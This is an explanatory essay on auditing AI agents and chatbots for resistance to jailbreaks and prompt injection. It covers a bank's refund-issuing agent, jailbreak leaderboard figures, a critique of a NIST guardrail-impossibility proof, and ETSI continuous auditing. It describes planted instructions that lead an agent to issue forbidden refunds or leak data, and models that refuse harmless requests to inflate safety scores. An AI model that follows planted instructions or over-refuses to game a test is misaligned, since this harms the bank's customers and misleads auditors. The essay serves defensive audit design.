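The bank's auditor has a contract with the bank, but the supplier controls the part of the agent that attackers deceive:

| Part of the system | Who controls it | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its refusal training | Supplier | Behaviour through the agent, plus whatever the supplier publishes |
| Supplier's filters | Supplier | Visible blocks, but not thresholds or hidden blocks unless the supplier shares them |
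| System prompt and document filter | Bank | Settings and behaviour |
| Proxy and refund limits | Bank | Settings and behaviour, by attempting forbidden refunds |

When a hidden instruction makes the agent issue a forbidden refund, the supplier and the bank can blame each other. The supplier can say that it warned customers about prompt injection, and the bank can say that it can't retrain the model. The auditor can check whether the supplier gave the warning that ETSI's provision 5.1.3-2 requires, and what the bank did about it. The bank should be responsible for the size of the loss, because it let the agent issue refunds and it sets the limit. The supplier should be responsible for the accuracy of its warnings and for telling the bank when the model changes.

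Owotogbe and colleagues originally had no requirement on this subject. Two of the practitioners in their survey raised the problem, so they added one: an audit should identify the outside models and services that a system depends on, assess what would happen if these failed or changed, and state how limited access restricts its conclusion. (The other practitioners never rated this requirement, because it was not in the survey.)

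An honest conclusion for the bank might be that release 4.2 passed with the supplier's model of 1 December, but that the auditor couldn't inspect the supplier's filters. In its next contract, the bank could ask for notice of every model change, a fixed model version during audits, and logs of blocked requests.

### Keeping the test set secret

If the bank sees the 240 scenarios in advance, it can adjust the filter to catch them without making the agent any safer, but it can't challenge a mistaken verdict if it never sees them. Brundage and colleagues want both protection against gaming and a chance for companies to correct factual errors. One way to provide both is to publish the types of attack beforehand, show the bank only the scenarios that succeeded, and replace those before the next test.

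The attacks are harder to hide from the supplier, because every hostile receipt passes through its service. The supplier could save the attacks and train its next model on them. That would improve the model against those particular attacks, but the bank's next result would look better than it should. The contract can forbid the supplier to train on audit traffic, though the bank would have trouble detecting a breach.

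### Who is qualified, and who pays

Accreditation can show that an auditor is competent, but the relevant standard depends on the kind of work. According to Jacobs and colleagues, accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers audits of management systems and doesn't by itself show that a firm can assess a technical system. ISO/IEC 17065, for firms that certify products, covers both organisational and technical questions. A firm accredited only under ISO/IEC 17021-1 could review the bank's threat analysis and interview its staff, but should bring in specialists to attack the agent. Even accreditation under ISO/IEC 17065 doesn't show that anyone at the firm is good at writing prompt injections, so the bank could ask candidates to attack an older release with known weaknesses and see how many they find.

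Desai, whose firm sells these services, argues that the work needs the expertise of both technical evaluators, who understand attacks and model behaviour, and assurance professionals, who know how to judge controls and evidence. AIUC and the American accountants' body AICPA now offer both kinds of expertise together by pairing a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification.

An auditor may also lack independence. If the firm that designed the bank's document filter also audits it, a bad result would embarrass the firm. An auditor who accepts a narrow scope can also produce a favourable report that is accurate but misleading, for example by testing the chat window but not uploaded receipts. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to state what they left out.

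Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. They also want an official body to oversee the auditors. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI, so they could gain from more demand for audits, though these rules would also restrict their own work.

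Desai points out that the White House accord doesn't yet define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires. Stan reports that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

### Permission to attack

The auditor needs written permission from both the bank and the supplier. The bank can authorise an attack on its own agent, but not on the supplier's service, which receives every hostile prompt. If the supplier's terms forbid such prompts, its abuse detection could suspend the bank's account during the audit and take the live agent offline. The permission should cover the dates, the test accounts, the permitted attacks and what happens to any customer data the agent reveals.

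Outside researchers have no such contract. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes calls for regulation that protects auditors and the people who build audit tools. Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors", which would legally protect good-faith testing only if the tester follows established practice. A researcher who used invented accounts and reported a working attack privately could qualify, but one who kept the refunds could not. The condition matters because the bank's payment records would look identical whether the hidden instruction was a security test or a fraud.

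## Should a standard set a pass mark, and how long should a pass count?

A standard should set numerical limits for harms that testers can define precisely, and keep a general duty for the rest. A pass should apply only to the version that testers attacked, and expire when the model, its tools or the known attacks change enough to make the result out of date.

### The case for a number

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one company's aim that its models should "robustly" resist manipulation and adversarial attacks. It argues that "precise thresholds should be given", since much of the value of such a commitment comes from knowing in advance what counts as robust. It also says companies should describe the attackers they have in mind and those attackers' resources.

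A numerical limit also makes a clause easier to enforce. If a clause allows three failures in 300 scenarios and testers record nine, the company can dispute the test but not the limit. Competitors also get equal treatment, because a cautious bank and a careless one must meet the same limit. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, says that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that companies decide for themselves how much protection is enough.

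Buyers could also compare products. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for "consistent verification against safety benchmarks that are public and interpretable". Taylor set up the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company.

### The case for a general duty

A fixed pass mark stays the same while attackers adapt. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a FAR.AI report by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), calls the right level of robustness "a complex question" because attackers vary and look for the weakest link. Products also differ, so a 1% limit may be too strict for a shop's chatbot without tools and too lenient for an agent that can pay out money. NIST said it left numbers out of its Generative AI Profile because the science of measurement is immature.

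Developers can also train their models on a published test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) keep the attacks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* secret partly for this reason. When they disguised 264 forbidden requests, the average share of unsafe answers from eight open models rose from 11.08% to 18.65%.

Three of the larger models, however, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may really be robust, may not have understood the disguised requests, or may refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, whatever it asks for. They point out that "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe", so if the last explanation is right, a developer could improve the score by making a model refuse harmless role play.

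A standard can address over-refusal by setting a second limit, on refusals of legitimate requests, as China's refusal test does. Keeping the test attacks secret makes it harder to train on them, even if the limit is public. The objection that attacks change is harder to answer. A general duty formally covers next year's attacks, but an auditor who finds one that works still has to show that the company should have withstood it.

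### Between a number and a general duty

One compromise is to publish the rules of a test and hide its questions. MLCommons already does this for its general safety benchmark, which splits more than 24,000 prompts per language between a public practice set and a private official one. For the jailbreak benchmark, authorised auditors and trusted researchers can review the underlying evidence under controlled conditions. This compromise only partly satisfies Taylor's call for public benchmarks, because a buyer still has to trust whoever holds the questions. Replacing the questions regularly gives more protection but makes results from different years harder to compare. A test could repeat a fifth of last year's questions to show whether the new set is easier.

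A standard can also specify how hard testers must try. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Timm and colleagues reason that developers have worked hardest on cyberattacks and biological weapons, so a model with weak safeguards in those areas probably has weak safeguards elsewhere. They combined 67 known jailbreak techniques in 1,000 random ways, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500 combinations. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than 75% of the forbidden requests in at least one subject.

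| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 designed by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations succeeded far more often, so a clause requiring "1,000 attacks" without specifying the testers' skill doesn't set a meaningful level of effort. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and these attacks often work best against strong models. Timm and colleagues state that meeting their standard "does not guarantee a secure model".

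The 75% threshold is harder for a tester to reach than it looks, because the automated judge undercounts successful jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and found that it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failures as successes. At those error rates, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and not count as universal. It would have to work on about 98% to reach the threshold. A standard that sets a pass mark therefore has to state whether the mark applies before or after correcting for the judge's errors.

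A standard could instead require companies to publish their attack success rates in a fixed format, per attempt and per goal, without setting a pass mark. Customers would then decide what to accept. This could work fairly well for prompt injection, because a company that buys a vulnerable email assistant is itself harmed when the assistant leaks data. It works less well for jailbreaks, because the people harmed, such as the victims of a nerve agent attack, didn't choose the chatbot. Disclosure can also help attackers, who can "shop around" for a model with weak safeguards, as Timm and colleagues warn.

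Finally, a standard can set separate limits according to the severity of the harm. The US policy proposal wants government agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, as the Department of Energy does for nuclear facilities. Averages hide the reason for doing this. In the MLCommons test, models rarely gave unsafe answers about mass-casualty weapons when asked plainly, but this was one of the two categories in which unsafe answers rose most under attack. Limits for a company's assistant might look like this:

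| Harm | Possible limit |
|---|---|
| Detailed help with a chemical weapon | Experts find no universal jailbreak in 500 hours |
| A customer's file reaches an outsider | No successes in 300 scenarios, with ten attempts each |
| A planted instruction distorts a summary | Successes in at most 5% of scenarios |

The first limit is measured in hours because a success rate would mean little here. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, anyone who learns of it can use it for most of the questions a weapon maker would ask.

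### Vassilev's proof

Apostol Vassilev of NIST argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) that no fixed set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt. If that is right, a standard can't sensibly demand perfect resistance, and a one-time test can't show that a system has it. NIST announced the argument on 9 June 2026 as a mathematical proof. It extends Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement.

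The proof uses three definitions:

- A policy Π sorts prompts into acceptable and unacceptable ones.
- Γ is the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks".
- A checker *C*(*T*, *p*) takes a statement *T* and a proposed proof *p*. It returns 1 only if *T* is true and *p* proves it. Vassilev treats every guardrail, from a content filter to an approval step, as a checker.

Vassilev first assumes that prompts can have any length, that computing power is unlimited, and that everything an AI system does is computation. The theorem then states that for any checker there is a true statement about forbidden prompts that the checker can never confirm, whatever proof it receives. The proof has five steps:

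1. Γ is infinite. Anyone can put a harmless sentence in front of a forbidden prompt to make a longer forbidden prompt, so there is no longest one.
2. Choose a number *n* and consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many forbidden prompts.
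3. Write a search program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
4. This program contains *n* only once, and writing *n* down takes about log₂ *n* bits. If the rest takes 10,000 bits and *n* is one million, the whole program has about 10,020 bits, far fewer than *n*.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would output *x*, although the checker had just accepted a proof that no such program exists. So the search never succeeds, and the checker never confirms any of these true statements.

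The five steps closely follow the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem and establish a limit on what a checker can prove about the lengths of programs. Vassilev's conclusion that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy" doesn't follow from this limit, because a filter can block a prompt without knowing how short a program could output it. The prompts in the proof also all come from Γ, so the policy blocks them by definition.

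The theorem applies even to a filter that blocks every prompt, though no prompt can get past such a filter. It also applies to a more useful system, such as a bank's chatbot that accepts only 50 fixed questions and rejects all other text. There are statements about program lengths that this chatbot can't prove, but no cleverly worded prompt can reach its model.

Vassilev's second version, for real systems that limit the length of a prompt, has a further problem. A limit of one million tokens allows about 32 million bits of text, so a program only slightly longer than that can print any prompt within the limit. But the search program has to contain the checker, and a filter with one billion parameters takes up about 16 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. No value of *n* can then be larger than the search program and still small enough for the statement to be true. Vassilev's analysis leaves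 out the size of the search program's fixed part, which does no harm when prompts can have any length but matters here.

There appears to be no published rebuttal of the proof, and some readers draw stronger conclusions from it than Vassilev does. The newsletter writer disesdi, who teaches a course on AI threat modelling, concludes that "AI is unsecurable through guardrails" and that the matter is no longer up for discussion.

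Even so, every useful filter can probably be bypassed by some prompt. The best evidence is that adaptive attackers have broken nearly every kind of filter that researchers have seriously tested. Vassilev also makes a sound practical argument that real prompt limits are too large for any organisation to test every possible text. Pérez-Acle proves something similar about programs. With a time limit, a checker can decide whether any program breaks a rule, but for some programs this takes nearly the whole limit.

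Even a correct proof that some prompt always gets through would not settle the debate about pass marks, because it wouldn't show how hard that prompt is to find or that an attack success rate below 1% is out of reach. A filter that failed on one prompt in a trillion trillion would be consistent with the proof and still pass any test in this field. Vassilev agrees that the proof gives attackers no method and leaves room to strengthen defences.

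In its announcement, NIST recommends constant red teaming, continuous updates to guardrails, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. Vassilev says the goal is to make a new attack take more resources than attackers have. A pass mark based on attacker effort fits that goal better than one based on success rates. The goal also requires repeated testing, because the resources an attack needs can fall at any time.

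### What makes a result out of date

Models change faster than most audits. Timm and colleagues began testing the latest models from four companies in the week of 29 June 2026. By the week of 13 July, they had newer models to test from three of them.

A newer version can be safer in some subjects but not in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. A company that reused its Grok 4.3 results for Grok 4.5 would have overestimated the risk for biological weapons and possibly underestimated it for the other subjects.

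How much to retest depends on what changed:

| Change | What the old result no longer shows | Reasonable retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | How often jailbreaks and injections succeed | The full test |
| Changed system prompt | How the model handles borderline requests and hostile text | A random sample of scenarios, then the full test if results get worse |
| New tool | What an attacker can do after a successful injection | Permission checks, plus every scenario that could use the tool |
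| New type of attack | How the product resists current attackers | The new attack, on the current version |

A limit on tool use can remain effective after a change of model if software outside the model enforces it. For example, a proxy that blocks refunds above €200 will still block them after the bank switches to another model supplier, so the auditor only has to confirm that nobody changed the proxy.

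New attacks are the easiest change to miss, because they change nothing in the company's own records. Somebody has to follow published research and decide when an attack is new enough to matter. A standards body could maintain a list and give companies 30 days to test each addition, so auditors wouldn't have to argue about which attacks a company should have known about.

### How continuous auditing works

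ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), known as TS 104 008, replaces the occasional audit with automated checks that run throughout a system's life. The specification is voluntary, and it acknowledges that the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require this method. It has six phases, shown here for a bank's customer-service agent that can issue refunds:

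1. **Scoping (A0).** The bank collects the requirements that apply to the agent. If they conflict, binding law comes before harmonised standards, which come before industry practice and the bank's own policies.
2. **Operationalization (A1).** The bank turns each requirement into something measurable, with a metric, a threshold, a method and a frequency. "Withstand adversarial attacks" might become "planted instructions produce a forbidden refund in no more than 2% of scenarios". The bank has to justify the threshold by how it uses the agent, and the people relying on the assessment approve the method.
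3. **Evidence gathering (A2).** Software collects logs, settings and test results.
4. **Analysis (A3).** Software compares the results with the thresholds and lists every deviation.
5. **Reporting (A4).** A report gives the agent's status as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, with links to the evidence.
6. **Follow-up (A5).** The bank fixes the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the fix worked.

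A new round of assessment can have a proactive or reactive trigger. Proactive triggers are planned, such as a weekly schedule or a system update, and every new model deployment triggers an assessment. Reactive triggers are events such as worse performance or a security anomaly. If a result misses its threshold, the assessor must revoke or adjust the system's conformity status.

ETSI's main example is an assistant that summarises customer support tickets and could leak personal data into its answers or logs. Software scans the answers and logs every week and after each deployment, and no more than 0.5% of entries may contain personal data. In the sample report, 0.3% do, so the assistant passes. In a second example, a sales-forecasting model scores 0.27 on an index with a limit of 0.20. It becomes "non-conformant (temporary)", and its maker gets eight days to correct it.

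Continuous auditing doesn't settle the debate about thresholds, as the 0.5% limit shows. The example's engineers chose that limit because their scanner raises false alarms and they considered a leak rate below 0.5% acceptable. A competitor could justify 2% in the same way and also pass. Under the self-assessment option, the company that sets the threshold also reviews the results.

### What to measure for jailbreaks and prompt injection

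Both examples measure ordinary operation, which isn't enough for these attacks. A month of logs without a forbidden refund may only mean that nobody tried to get one. The bank would have to attack its own agent regularly, as well as watch the live system:

| | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Regular attacks on a test copy | Share of forbidden requests that succeed within ten attempts | Share of scenarios in which planted text causes a forbidden action |
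| Regular harmless work | Share of legitimate requests that the system refuses | Share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes |
| Monitoring of the live system | Filter blocks, and accounts that keep rephrasing a blocked request | Tool calls that the proxy blocked, and what the agent had just read |
| Daily settings check | Filter version and threshold | Tools, permissions and approved recipients |

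The settings check is best suited to automation, because software can compare current permissions with the approved list and report any difference within minutes. Attack tests are least suited to it. If the same attacks ran every week, engineers would eventually tune the filter to them, so skilled testers would have to add new ones every few months.

Frequent testing also produces more failed tests by chance. Suppose the agent's true failure rate is 1%, the limit is 2%, and the bank tests 300 new scenarios each week. The agent has about a 3% chance of exceeding the limit in any given week, but about an 82% chance of doing so at least once in a year. If the bank lost its certificate after one failed test, it would probably lose it within a year, even though the agent's true failure rate is half the limit. Requiring a second failed test on fresh scenarios before revoking the certificate would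 cut the yearly risk to about 5%.

ETSI addresses part of this by requiring companies to identify sources of uncertainty, including randomness in the AI system. If the measuring tool contains AI, such as a language model that judges replies, the uncertainty assessment must cover that too. But ETSI only recommends that companies quantify the variation, so a report could still give a result of 1.9% against a limit of 2% without saying how much that result varies.

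Under the specification, the supplier of a rented model can also publish its assessment results through an interface that the bank's software reads automatically. If the model lost its conformity status, the bank's own assessment would show this at the next check. The supplier would have to agree to provide the results, and the results would cover only the model, not the bank's tools.

### Certificates, bounties and incident reports

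A fixed-term certificate is easy to use because a customer only has to check a date. The usual three-year term of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is reasonable for a company's management procedures, which change slowly, but far too long for an attack success rate. ETSI describes a "living certificate", under which a certification body's software continuously reads the company's evidence and can automatically renew or revoke the certificate. The company is liable for the integrity of the evidence. For attack tests, the certification body should also supply the attacks, since a company that chooses its own could keep its certificate by picking easy ones.

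| Method | When it could reveal a new weakness | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year certificate with yearly audits | At the next audit | Anything that changes in between |
| Continuous auditing | At the next automated round | Attacks that nobody has added to the tests |
| Bug bounty | When an outsider finds and reports it | Weaknesses that outsiders have no time, access or reason to look for |
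| Incident reporting | After an attack on the live system | Attacks that nobody notices |

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report weaknesses, so it can bring in attacks that the company's own testers didn't think of. An unclaimed reward is weak evidence of security by itself, because perhaps nobody tried. The evidence is much stronger if a bank offers €10,000 for obtaining a forbidden refund and 200 people spend 2,000 hours trying without success. An auditor should therefore ask for the number of participants, the hours they spent, and the reports the bank rejected.

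A verified bounty report could also trigger a new assessment, but it shouldn't cancel a certificate immediately. A bank that lost its certificate after every valid report would have a strong reason to reject reports or close the programme. A better rule would give the bank a fixed time to limit the damage and fix the weakness, and suspend the certificate only if the same attack still works afterwards.

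Incident reports show what real attackers achieve, which no test can fully reproduce. ETSI lists them among the evidence that a continuous audit must use where applicable. They are least reliable for covert prompt injections, because neither customers nor staff notice anything to report. If a covert injection made the bank's agent send a customer's address to a merchant, the bank would find the leak only by comparing the agent's outgoing messages with what each case required it to send.
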